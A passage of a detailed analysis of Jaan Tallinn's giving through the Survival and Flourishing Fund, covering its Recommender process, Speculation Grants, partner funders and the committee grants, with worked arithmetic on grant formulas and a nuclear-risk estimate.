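One exception is the Longevity Research Institute, which studies ageing and had received money through SFF. In a comment on the 2020 report, a reader asked whether Tallinn had lost interest in such work. He replied that he had always considered extending human life less important than "civilisation's life extension", by which he meant reducing the risk of human extinction or collapse. He was happy to support both, especially since they did not compete much for the same talent. He believed the institute simply had not applied to the more recent rounds.

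A group can drop off SFF's list without the Recommenders having turned against it. In this case, the group probably dropped off because it hadn't applied, and the public learned that it hadn't applied only because someone happened to ask.

In 2022, another reader asked about Tallinn's interest in funding software for the public good. The reader suggested that open-source code can make a society more resilient, but that others can also misuse it. Tallinn agreed, and wrote that possible harmful side effects could spoil the expected value of nearly every project aimed at the long-term future, because such projects often rely on several steps of cause and effect.

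The more steps a grant depends on, the less likely it is to work as planned. Suppose a grant pays for a report, the report has to persuade officials, the officials have to pass a rule, and the rule has to make AI development safer. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of going as planned, the whole plan works about 41 percent of the time. Otherwise the grant may achieve nothing, or it may do damage, for instance by producing a badly written rule that shuts out a better one. If the damage is about as large as the benefit and happens almost as often, the grant is worth very little even though each step was likely to succeed.

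Tallinn came back to this two years later, in reply to a reader of the 2023 report who proposed encouraging people in politics to read fiction about clear reasoning. He answered that the top priority was to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", meaning the competition to build ever more powerful AI, and that success would leave time for more deliberate projects. He liked the reader's idea because he was confident it would do more good than harm, which he said was surprisingly rare.

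Tallinn's public position has since become more specific. In a BBC interview in December 2026, he called for a moratorium on training further AI models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him as saying that "that process needs to stop". People could keep using existing models in the meantime, according to Daily Baltic's summary of the interview, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). He worries that models could begin to improve themselves without human involvement. He also considered the US government's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's models a step in the right direction, although he is a major investor in the company. This is decent evidence that his investment does not dictate what he says about AI policy. It is weaker evidence about his grants, since a donor could hold these views and still be reluctant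 to fund a harsh critic of Anthropic.

In response to the 2024 report, a reader pointed out that Tallinn is European but spends a lot of his money in the United States. Tallinn replied that both his philanthropy and his investments depended on the options available, and that the reason was also partly historical. When he became interested in AI safety, apart from a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he found his collaborators there.

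The answer is believable, and it points to a possible weakness. If early contacts still affect where the money goes, a capable group in Warsaw could lose out to an equally capable one in Berkeley without anyone having compared the two. A new panel of Recommenders each round should help a little, provided the new members come from different circles.

### Whether to spend faster

Another reader of the 2024 report asked whether Tallinn had an "end game" for his giving, given his timelines (his expectations about when AI will transform the world). Tallinn said he had no plan. His timelines were quite uncertain, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

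The first reason is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about the date is a reason to spend sooner. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that money stops being useful. A dollar held for five years then has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of still being useful. To justify the wait, a dollar that is still useful would have to do about 1.7 times as much good as one spent today. That could happen if the investments grow quickly or much better projects come along, but anyone who favors waiting needs to argue that it will.

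The second reason is more serious. If the remaining projects are weak or might do harm, giving faster achieves little. But this concern is hard to reconcile with what happens in SFF's rounds. In a comment on Matching Pledges, which tie part of a grant to outside fundraising, Tallinn described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested". The suggestions for other donors that SFF published after the 2025 round are also evidence against it.

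Both statements can be true, since many groups may be competing for the money while the donor doubts that the next million would do much good. But the Recommenders evidently saw worthwhile uses for more money than Tallinn provided, and he has not publicly explained why he didn't give more.

### After the pledge

The five-year pledge ended with 2024. In his report on that year, Tallinn wrote that his philanthropy would continue. He had already made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. He did not announce a new multi-year minimum.

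The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Tallinn as the only Funder of its 2025 round and later expected the round to distribute $34.92 million, about three and a half times his opening pledge of $10 million. So his giving, at least through SFF, did not drop sharply after his commitment ended.

It is unclear whether Tallinn published a total for 2025. In February 2026, the newest post on his LessWrong profile was still the report on 2024, but it was too early to expect the next one, since all five reports had come out between 23 April and 20 May of the following year. He had only promised a minimum up to 2024, so he had no commitment to report on for 2025.

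SFF's grant list gives some idea of Tallinn's giving in 2026. It includes $1,305,000 from him for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and $312,000 for the AI Objectives Institute. When Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both fund a group, SFF lists their amounts separately, such as $112,000 and $239,000 for AI Impacts. Readers can therefore add up what each gave through the round, but the list leaves out Tallinn's other gifts.

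Tallinn's wealth has grown far more than his reported giving. In November 2026 an Estonian business newspaper estimated his fortune at €15.5 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier (Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026)). The grants he reported for 2020 to 2024 total less than 1 percent of that €15.5 billion.

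That comparison is somewhat unfair to him. He was much less wealthy when he made those grants, and early investors often cannot sell their shares right after a listing. Keeping the shares has also left him with more to give away. But a pledge in ETH is no longer a good measure of what he can afford. If he renewed it on the old terms and ETH's lowest price for the year was again $2,100, he would owe $42 million for that year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of his estimated wealth.

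## 2021: a Recommender describes a round from the inside

Tallinn's answers to readers are mostly about his giving as a whole. In December 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz published a very long account of a single round, SFF's second of that year, in which he had been a Recommender. He described the meetings, listed what he thought the process rewarded and gave his opinion of more than a dozen applicants by name.

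Many of the people around SFF came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Mowshowitz has friends in the movement but does not belong to it, and he thinks parts of it are badly wrong. He is a good witness to what happened in the meetings, but his explanations of why his colleagues liked a project are often theories about a movement he distrusts.

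### Six people and four meetings

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2021) gave a deadline of 23 August and a likely total of $8 million to $12 million, to be distributed at the end of November. The six Recommenders therefore had about three months at most to direct the money, which came to $9.6 million.

According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn picked candidates, asked whether they wanted to take part, and then chose the panel using some rules of thumb and a random element. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes disclosed their names, while the other three stayed anonymous.

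The work went roughly like this:

1. The Recommenders looked through the list of applicants and declared conflicts of interest.
2. At the first meeting, they voted on those conflicts and found out who wanted to investigate which group.
3. Everyone drew a first curve for each organisation, and some Recommenders spoke to applicants.
4. At the second meeting and an optional extra one, they voted on what to discuss. The software pointed out where their scores disagreed.
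5. They kept revising their scores until late in the last meeting, when the scores became final.
6. The Funders decided how much each Recommender directed, and the software allocated the money.

The list also included an imaginary organisation called "hold". Money that a Recommender gave to "hold" went back to the Funders for future rounds, so every real applicant had to look like a better use of the money than saving it.

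Mowshowitz does not say how many hours he worked or how many groups applied, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from his account. But he says clearly that time was short. The panel investigated only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. He admits that some six- and seven-figure grants had "remarkably little backing those decisions up". His admission is believable because it reflects badly on him too. He suggested hiring assistants to look into every applicant before the Recommenders started.

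Mowshowitz says little about what the Funders saw. Tallinn was available to answer questions about his goals, and Mowshowitz knew that a Recommender who went "sufficiently rogue" could lose much of their share and not be invited back.

Excluding money returned through "hold", the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. With six Recommenders and $9.6 million, the largest share must have been between about $1.7 million and $2.7 million. It would reach $2.7 million only if the other five had equal shares. Even if Mowshowitz had the largest share, the other five directed more than 70 percent of the money.

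Mowshowitz's account also offers some evidence on whether Recommenders misreport their scores to make others pay for a shared favourite, which the formula leaves open. Several Recommenders often agreed that a group deserved funding, and by the last meeting they could see roughly what the final grants would be and how changing a score would affect them. Mowshowitz writes that "strategic options were abundant", but that he decided to trust the process and thinks everyone else did too. He can vouch for his own scores, but he has only an impression of what the others did, and he could have formed the same impression if someone had manipulated their scores carefully.

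He also noticed that nobody's scores differed by orders of magnitude, although he thinks honest estimates of impact would. The Recommenders mostly ranked the groups and chose numbers to match. So even if SFF published the scores, a 10 wouldn't mean that a Recommender thought a group was twice as valuable as one with a 5.

Mowshowitz also explains why SFF dropped the veto that had kept disputed grants off its list. He would have felt obliged to veto one grant, because not doing so would have looked like approval. Others had similar worries, and the panel unanimously agreed to give it up. This kept the list complete without implying that all six endorsed every grant on it.

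### What the process rewards

Mowshowitz lists ten things that help an applicant get money, and stresses that they are not what he would like applicants to do. An applicant should:

- apply at all, since applying costs little;
- ask for a lot, and have a believable plan for spending it;
- tell a clear story about its impact that fits a familiar cause;
- seem competent and committed to that cause;
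- know insiders, but not so well that it creates a conflict of interest;
- avoid obvious risks of harm and associations that make people uncomfortable;
- not get caught lying.

He published the list partly because insiders know much of this already, and keeping it secret puts outsiders at a further disadvantage.

The advice to ask for a lot follows from the shape of the curves, which were straight lines by default. Suppose a Recommender values a group's first dollar at 10 and thinks the group can use $200,000, so the line falls to 0 there. If the Recommender would rather hold the money once another dollar is worth less than 4, the grant is $120,000, the point where the line reaches 4.

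If the group convinces the Recommender that it could use $400,000, the line falls half as fast and the grant doubles to $240,000. If it instead convinces the Recommender that its work is twice as good, the first dollar is worth 20, but the grant rises only to $160,000.

In general, the grant is *L* × (1 − *t*/*v*), where *L* is the amount the group can use, *v* is the value of its first dollar and *t* is the value at which the Recommender stops funding the group. When *t* is low, the grant depends mostly on *L*.

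Mowshowitz thought the bar was low in 2021. He writes that any one Recommender in charge of the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly had to convince one person that funding it was better than doing nothing. He blamed the cryptocurrency boom, which had produced more money than there were obvious ways to spend. Tallinn's later remark that SFF's funds were heavily contested suggests that this has changed. With a high *t*, quality matters more than capacity, so the advice to ask for a lot may be out of date.

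The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) made it easy to ask for more money. Applicants gave a base request and a minimum, and could add a maximum and a larger "ambitious request" with its own budget. Filling in the ambitious request gave Recommenders a reason to draw a longer curve. Recommenders could adjust the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz believes they didn't adjust it enough.

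His point about insiders follows from the shortage of time, because a Recommender who knows an applicant, or trusts someone who does, can skip hours of research. Insiders are also more likely to hear about the fund, and people feel more comfortable with them.

Conflict-of-interest rules limit this only a little. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about a group but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion, though any of the others could still fund it. Mowshowitz had to sit out the decision on Lightcone, which he thinks cost it a decent amount of money. Conflicts were hard to avoid in such a small field. Habryka, who ran Lightcone, was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, another applicant in the round. That fund had requested $1 million to $1.5 million from SFF earlier in the year, according to its *May 2021* (2021) grant report.

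Under the formula, one Recommender's low score cannot stop another from funding a project. In the discussions, however, people often deferred to each other's worries about harm, and several groups that someone had wanted to fund got nothing. Mowshowitz thinks this favoured modest, safe projects over ambitious ones. He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative scores that everyone could see. This seems a clear improvement, although he admits that every mathematical fix he tried created new incentives to cheat.

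He also reports that most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in their application titles, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement. He counts Lightcone as one of them. The titles are a rough measure because SFF wrote them as "project@charity", so an EA charity's name may mean only that a project needed a fiscal sponsor. Alpenglow@CEA, for example, received its money through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

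Mowshowitz has better evidence from the meetings, where most of his colleagues reasoned in EA terms and only one shared many of his doubts. Even so, the panel may not have favoured EA groups over equally good rivals. If most of the serious applicants were EA groups, any panel would probably have given those groups most of the money.

### Why he liked some groups and not others

The Charter Cities Institute promotes new cities with their own laws. Mowshowitz hoped such cities would allow things that rich countries don't, such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. When he called the institute, its staff told him that this was not what they did. He admired their honesty but decided that the work was outside SFF's mission. The institute could learn from his account that he objected to the fit and not to the quality of its work, which it could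 not have learned from a list of grants.

The Topos Institute applied late, and Mowshowitz considered its application even though SFF had warned that Recommenders did not have to. He found strong mathematicians working on difficult problems that they thought important for AI safety, and was excited to fund them. He later regretted not giving them more, and blamed the default curves and Topos's decision to ask for only a reasonable amount. Topos is the clearest real example behind his advice to ask for a lot.

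He also admits that he may have been wrong to decide against PrivateARPA, a proposal to improve how people do science. His notes on it had disappeared by the time he wrote the post, and he worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions.

The AI Objectives Institute was the only recipient he considered actively harmful, and the one he would have vetoed. He mostly hinted at his reasons in the post, but when a reader asked for them in the comments, he said the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. One of its co-founders replied that the group was trying hard not to have such an agenda and had probably explained itself badly. The group's idea was that markets, like AI systems, can pursue incomplete goals, and that attempts to correct them can also backfire.

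Mowshowitz agreed to talk but said the institute's public writing seemed to show a clear agenda. The exchange gave other donors both sides of the argument and let the institute see how a reader had understood its website, though it did not settle who was right.

### ALLFED and the chance of nuclear war

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) looks for cheap ways to feed people after a nuclear war or a similar catastrophe. Mowshowitz wanted to fund it because hardly anyone else was doing this work. Some of his colleagues doubted that it could grow, that its ideas were practical, or that amateurs should still be leading a field that academics had entered. Another concern, about its honesty, centred on one number.

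That number was the yearly chance of nuclear war, which ALLFED used to estimate how much good it did. According to the complaint Mowshowitz relayed, ALLFED had averaged a range of survey estimates without allowing for the fact that each year without a war is evidence of a lower risk. Someone had told ALLFED about the error, but ALLFED had not corrected it.

The complaint probably reduced ALLFED's grant. Elsewhere in the post, Mowshowitz describes an unnamed organisation, presumably ALLFED, whose grant was large but substantially smaller than expected because it had failed to correct an invalid calculation.

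ALLFED replied in the comments that it relied on a study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because its leaders wrongly believed they were under attack. In a simplified version of their model, this happens in three steps:

1. Two separate warning systems, such as a satellite and a radar, give a false alarm, and officers hold a "Threat Assessment Conference".
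2. The officers become highly confident that the attack is real and call a "Missile Attack Conference" to brief the country's leaders.
3. The leaders decide to launch.

The yearly risk is the expected number of false alarms multiplied by the chance of each later step.

According to ALLFED, the study used the historical record to estimate those later steps. It started from a uniform prior, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If something has not happened in *n* opportunities, this gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). For example, after ten false alarms that went no further, the estimated chance of the next one going further would be 1/12, or about 8 percent. The absence of launches had therefore already lowered the estimate, and lowering it again for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

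This is a good answer if the complaint was about the past, but another commenter thought it was about the future and gave an example. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the yearly risk of war is 20 percent, and a 50 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average risk for next year is 10.5 percent. Applying that average to each of the next ten years gives a 67 percent chance of at least one war.

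That is too high. The chance of war within ten years is 89 percent if the yearly risk is 20 percent and about 10 percent if it is 1 percent, which averages to 49 percent. The commenter wrote 45 percent, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. Each peaceful year makes the lower risk more likely, and after ten of them the estimate for the following year falls to about 3 percent. ALLFED's point about double counting doesn't apply here, because no study can have already included years that haven't happened.

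The correction matters most when the estimate is very uncertain, as ALLFED's was. One of ALLFED's earlier models took its range for the risk of nuclear war, 0.02 to 7 percent a year, from Barrett and colleagues. At 7 percent a year, the chance of going 72 years without a nuclear war would be only about half a percent. Those 72 years are therefore strong evidence against the top of the range but hardly any evidence against the bottom.

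ALLFED also noted that the study excluded deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the total risk could be higher. That is a fair point, but it does not fix the calculation for the part the study covers. ALLFED added that even a much lower risk would not change its overall conclusion. Mowshowitz had already reached a similar view from his own rough estimate, so he imposed only a moderate penalty.

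After the post came out, he spent several hours on the phone with Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED and wrote to the person who first pointed out the error. ALLFED then lowered its estimate to account for the peaceful years since the study's data ended, and lowered it further for future years. To avoid overclaiming, it did not add the other kinds of war to compensate. It still found its work highly competitive with AI safety.

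Mowshowitz was satisfied with the correction and concluded that ALLFED had not understood the error. In the original post he had imagined a different explanation, which was sympathetic but seems to have been wrong. He thought an outsider might reasonably refuse to correct a number if insiders got away with similar mistakes and would hold the correction against the outsider.

A public post cleared this up after four meetings had not. ALLFED already knew that someone disputed its number, but now it could see that people deciding on its funding had treated the dispute as a question of honesty, and it could respond. Readers could follow the argument and check the arithmetic, including the commenter's. But the correction came too late to affect that round's grant, and in the meantime ALLFED faced a public suggestion that it was dishonest.

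### Objections and silences

Some readers objected to the post's tone. One found it hard to think of something as both "deeply, deeply wrong" and unusually good, and worried that such strong language would bias people. Mowshowitz replied that someone can think the National Football League is exceptional and still find its handling of concussions deeply wrong. His reply explains his own attitude but does not really address the worry that the language would bias readers.

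Another reader noticed a possible double standard. Mowshowitz was suspicious of groups that want more money or influence for people like themselves, yet he praised Lightcone, which wanted to provide offices, meals and practical help to people in his own circle. The objection is reasonable, though he had partly anticipated it in the post by listing his ties to Lightcone and telling readers not to treat him as an objective source.

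Mowshowitz strongly opposed projects to persuade company founders and heirs to donate. He meant to write that the money would probably do "net harm" but typed "not harm", which could mislead readers. He corrected the error on LessWrong after a reader pointed it out, but the copy on the EA Forum still had it.

The objection that matters most to other donors was about what he left out. When a reader asked why he had not linked to the AI Objectives Institute's website, he answered that even negative attention is "like oxygen" for a charity. He had named the institute only because it had received money, and he did not name several other groups he distrusted. A reader saw some sense in this but pointed out that others might benefit from knowing which groups he was sceptical about. As a result of his approach, readers learn more about the recipients he disliked than about the applicants he considered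 worst.

He had other reasons for holding back. Donors might copy his opinions instead of investigating for themselves, and future applicants might learn to fake what he was looking for. He also expected to make mistakes and to lose a lot of time to arguments.

Some opinions may be missing because applicants didn't give permission to publish them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application form asked separately for permission to disclose that a group had applied, its base request, its reviewers' scores and their written comments. SFF told applicants that some reviewers might look more favourably on those who agreed. A Recommender could publish reasons with the applicant's permission, but an outsider can't tell whether an opinion is missing because the applicant refused, the Recommender was cautious or the Recommender had nothing to say.

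For grants that his colleagues directed, Mowshowitz could sometimes report little more than the outcome. He thought the panel was far too eager to give money to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism movement. A question he asked in a meeting clarified the matter for another Recommender, who then gave money to the fund. He doesn't name the Recommender or say what the question clarified.

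## 2022 to 2024: Speculation Grants, partner funders and the Initiative Committee

Mowshowitz's panel had about three months to do its work, and groups that couldn't wait that long had to find money elsewhere. From 2022, SFF let selected individuals approve grants between rounds. By the end of 2024, Tallinn had also funded Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme for quick decisions, and a committee that chooses recipients without taking applications. SFF publishes the recipients and amounts for all of these, but rarely says who chose a particular grant.

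### The people who approve Speculation Grants

In 2022, SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers and gave them budgets totalling about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. That is about $200,000 each, the same sum Aaronson had to distribute. By February 2025 there were about 40 volunteers, now called Speculators, with about $20 million between them. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, each budget is an entry in a spreadsheet and Tallinn's donations pay for the grants, so the Speculators never handle the money.

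Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses each Speculator. Speculators can stay anonymous, but 18 have agreed to be named, including Critch, Habryka, Soares, Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Four of the six named Recommenders in 2024 are also on the list of Speculators, as are five of the nine in 2025. The same person can therefore approve a group's early grant and later score its application.

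Some Speculators also work for groups that receive these grants. In 2025, Habryka's Lightcone received a Speculation Grant of $150,000, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, received one of $215,000. Presumably other people approved them, but SFF doesn't publish who approved each grant.

The first published list has 24 grants worth $1.7 million. Eight of them, totalling $190,000, went to educational groups such as the Eugene Math Circle and the Summer Science Program. A reader might guess that these eight were Aaronson's, because the total is close to his $200,000 and a computer scientist is likely to support such groups. There is no similar clue for most of the list.

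### How a Speculator's budget grows

A Speculator's budget shrinks with each grant, and SFF tops it up after the next round according to how the Recommenders value what the Speculator funded. SFF calls this arrangement an "impact future". Its own example follows an imaginary Speculator called Alice:

1. Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000.
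2. In the next round, the software values the first $50,000 recommended for the institute. The most valuable dollar Tallinn grants in the round counts as 1, and all others count as 1 or less. Suppose the total comes to 33,000.
3. Tallinn sets a sum for topping up all the Speculators' budgets. Suppose it is three times the total value of their grants, measured in the same way.
4. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so she now has $249,000.

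If Tallinn had set the sum at one times the total value, Alice would have got back $33,000 and ended with $183,000. She needs a multiplier of about 1.5 to break even. The Speculators share a sum that Tallinn fixes, so she also gets less if the others choose better. If Alice is a Recommender in that round, SFF leaves out her scores when it values her grant. SFF does not say whether it also leaves them out when it decides how much the institute should receive.

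The system rewards Speculators for predicting what the next panel will like. That should discourage careless grants, but it may also discourage a Speculator from backing something the panel is likely to overlook. SFF tells Speculators they are free to make such grants, though they will probably have less to give afterwards.

Small grants also tend to earn more back per dollar, because a group's first dollars are usually worth the most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recipients, of which 71 have a Speculation Grant, and 40 of those grants are exactly $10,000 or $20,000. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, got $10,000 early and a recommendation of $522,000. Longview is unlikely to have needed the $10,000 urgently, so a Speculator probably approved it to get the application into the round.

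### An entry condition

An application now needs a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed consideration. Without one, it is considered only if a Recommender adds it directly, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes as rare. SFF says over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

That 95 percent covers only the applications that were evaluated, so it isn't an applicant's chance of getting a grant. Suppose 400 groups apply, Speculators approve 100 of them, and Recommenders add five more. Then 100 of the 105 evaluated applications, or 95 percent, have a Speculation Grant, but the panel never evaluates the other 295. The announcements for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds don't include the number of applicants, so the rejection rate at this stage is unknown.

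The condition must be fairly recent. In the first half of 2023, only 11 of the 30 entries in the results had a Speculation Grant, so the 95 percent figure cannot apply to that round.

A Speculator can approve an application up to two weeks after the deadline, which leaves time to compare all the applications. Approval from one Speculator is enough, just as one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough later. The results do not list applicants who fail at this stage or give the reasons they failed.

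SFC can also refuse to help carry out a grant that it considers too risky. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine members, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which both received recommendations that year. SFC first told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel could veto grants, then corrected this and said the panel's opinions were only advice. SFC typically shows Speculators and Recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the Funders see who gave which. It makes sense to ask groups that know the field, though some of them may be judging their competitors.

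### When the early grant is larger than the recommendation

Suppose a group has already received a Speculation Grant of *Y*, and the round recommends *Z*. SFF then recommends a further payment of max(0, *Z* − *Y*), so the group's total is whichever of the two is larger. These are two cases from the 2025 results:

| | Secure AI Project | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation Grant (*Y*) | $520,000 | $120,000 |
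| Recommendation (*Z*) | $383,000 | $548,000 |
| Further payment | $0 | up to $428,000 |
| Total | $520,000 | up to $548,000 |

Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, keeps the $137,000 above its recommendation. METR, which tests what AI models can do, has its $120,000 deducted from its recommendation. The remaining $428,000 is a one-to-one Matching Pledge, so METR had to raise $428,000 elsewhere by 30 September 2026 to receive all of it. If it had raised $200,000, its total would have been $320,000.

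Adding the three figures in METR's row gives $1,096,000, twice the correct maximum. METR received the larger recommendation in the round, but Secure AI Project had more money that did not depend on outside donors.

Speculation Grants can also be conditional. In 2025, $0.88 million in Speculation Grants were Matching Pledges. The cumulative list marks MIRI's whole recommendation of $1,607,000 as a Matching Pledge, apparently including its Speculation Grant.

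Seven groups received more through Speculation Grants than the 2025 round recommended for them, and the excess totaled $0.59 million. In 2024, there were also seven such groups, and the excess totaled $0.85 million. More than half of the 2024 excess went to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which had a Speculation Grant of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000.

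A gap of that size is strong evidence that a Speculator and the Recommenders disagreed, but neither side's reasons appear in the results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund handles these cases inconsistently in its cumulative list. It lists the larger amount for the lab in 2024, $480,000, but the smaller amount for Secure AI Project in 2025, $383,000. Anyone comparing the two years needs the original tables.

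### Other people's money

Jed McCaleb was the first outside donor to take part repeatedly. His grants came to $250,000 in each of the two 2020 rounds and about the same in each of the two 2021 rounds. He seems to have set aside about that much each time, whatever the size of the round, which may explain why he has only a single grant, of $250,000, in late 2021. He does not appear as a Funder after 2021, and Tallinn is the only one listed for 2022.

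The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined as a Funder in 2023. It had received $640,000 from SFF's rounds in 2019 and 2020. The results for the first half of 2023 don't separate its grants from Tallinn's. In the second half, it gave about $1.5 million to four groups, all of which Tallinn also funded. FLI gave the Oxford China Policy Lab $252,000, and Tallinn gave it $1,000.

Those amounts don't necessarily mean that FLI liked the lab and Tallinn didn't, because funders can also divide grants by what each can easily pay for. FLI and Tallinn probably did so in a 2024 round for work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), devices built into AI chips to enforce limits on their use. FLI contributed $1 million, Tallinn $2.7 million and Blake Borgeson $400,000. All of FLI's money went to universities and charities, and all of Tallinn's went to companies.

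Dustin Moskovitz later contributed far more than any of these donors. He is listed on 70 of the 115 entries for 2026, with amounts totaling about $29 million. The largest is $3,011,000 for Lightcone.

Lightcone has since started its own platform for several donors, Lightcone Commons, which has completed its first round. It offers to help donors split the cost of projects they all want to fund, without committing money in advance.

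### Lightspeed Grants and the $21.29 million total

Lightspeed Grants was an earlier Lightcone programme, with Tallinn as its largest Funder. Applicants who needed an answer in less than 60 days could ask for a "venture grant". According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, members of SFF's Speculation Grants program could fund these from their existing budgets.

Lightspeed ran alongside SFF's round in the second half of 2023, with different Recommenders. At Tallinn's request, SFF included Lightspeed's grants in its own announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected a total of $21.29 million to go out:

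- $9.62 million that Lightspeed had recommended;
- $9.16 million that SFF's own round had recommended;
- $2.51 million that recipients had already been granted beyond those recommendations.

SFF described the total as above its estimate of $9 million to $21 million, but its own recommendations were at the very bottom of that range.

Lightspeed decided its amounts first, and SFF's panel took them into account to avoid funding the same need twice. An SFF recommendation was therefore in addition to a Lightspeed grant, whereas a Speculation Grant counted towards the recommendation. Lightspeed split its grants into two parts, and a large Speculation Grant could replace the second but not the first.

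Four recipients show how this worked. The last column is what SFF's cumulative list gives for the same round:

| | Lightspeed, first tranche | Lightspeed, second tranche | SFF round | Earlier grant | Intended total | Cumulative list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $411,600 | $60,977 | $404,000 | none | $876,577 | $464,000 |
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $713,000 | $55,000 |
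| SERI MATS | $0 | $297,818 | $48,000 | $885,000 | $885,000 | $345,000 |
| MIT (Tegmark group) | $0 | $0 | $223,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $223,000 |

The total for FAR AI, a research group, is the sum of its three amounts. Orthogonal, another research group, keeps its first tranche of $438,000, but its Speculation Grant of $275,000 replaces the second tranche of $55,000, so its total is $713,000. For SERI MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, the Speculation Grant is larger than all the other amounts combined and replaces them.

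Tallinn awarded the $1 million for the physicist Max Tegmark's group on his own, before the round ended. Although it was not a Speculation Grant, SFF applied the same rule to it.

To avoid counting Orthogonal's $55,000 twice, SFF treats it as Lightspeed money in the total recommended and as part of the Speculation Grant in the total paid out. The remaining $220,000 of the Speculation Grant is part of the $2.51 million. Eight recipients had excess amounts like this, which add up to $2.51 million, including $777,000 from Tallinn's grant to MIT.

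The cumulative list is much less reliable for this round. It leaves out the first Lightspeed tranche and the larger early grants. It shows only $55,000 for Orthogonal, the part that its Speculation Grant had replaced.

It also omits nearly 70 smaller projects that only Lightspeed funded, many of them apparently one-person efforts. The original announcement lists these under names such as "Hu Alignment Upskilling", but SFF gives the receiving charity as "TBD" (to be determined), and the purpose also as "TBD" instead of the usual "General support".

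### The Initiative Committee

In 2024, SFF set up the Initiative Committee to make grants without taking applications. The committee contacts groups it thinks could help with its priorities, sometimes to propose a specific project. Tallinn discusses ideas with SFF's advisors Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad and with two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or reject a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* gives an email address for suggestions, but SFF does not promise to read everything sent there.

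The committee's list for 2024 has 28 entries totalling about $16.6 million, not far below the $19.86 million for that year's main round. The largest is $4 million for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, which is more than twice the largest recommendation in the main round. Two entries of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros's work on flexHEGs are identical, so one may be a duplicate.

The Center for AI Safety received money through both channels in 2024, so its entries are easy to compare:

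| | Main round | Initiative Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,146,000 | $1,000,000 and $300,000 |
| Stated purpose | General support | General support; research relevant to export controls |
| Breakdown of support | One amount for each group of Recommenders | None |
| Earlier Speculation Grant | $50,000 | Not shown |
| People named | 6 of 12 Recommenders, and Tallinn | Tallinn, Critch and Rogstad |
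| Public objections | Marked with asterisks; none here | No such marks |

The committee's entries sometimes list a more informative purpose, since the committee can propose projects itself. Examples include developing the CatColab software and a flexHEG prototype. SFF does not publish the votes, so readers can't tell whether a grant passed unanimously or by one vote, or what majority it needed.

Anonymity may help voters reject a friend's project without damaging the friendship, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest. Because Tallinn takes part in the discussions, the voters know what the donor thinks, which could make it harder to vote against a project he likes.

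The committee can also pay people whom an S-Process round could not fund directly. In 2024 it gave Mowshowitz $200,000 as an "unconditional gift". He was a Recommender that year, advising Tallinn on where to send other money. SFF disclosed both facts, though on separate pages and without the gift's date. The gift matters to anyone judging how independent the panel was, although it is not evidence that he changed a score to please Tallinn.

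SFF lists only the year, which also makes the round's own results harder to interpret. In 2024, Lightcone received $1,720,000 in general support from the committee and a recommendation of $513,500 from the main round. If the committee's money came first, the Recommenders may have thought highly of Lightcone but seen less need for more funding. If it came afterwards, the committee may have decided that the round had given too little.

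SFF's cumulative list includes results from 2026 but no Initiative Committee grants after 2024. SFF warns that recent recommendations may be missing, so the committee may have stopped making grants or may have made later ones that aren't listed.

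## 2024 to 2026: recommendations broken down by track

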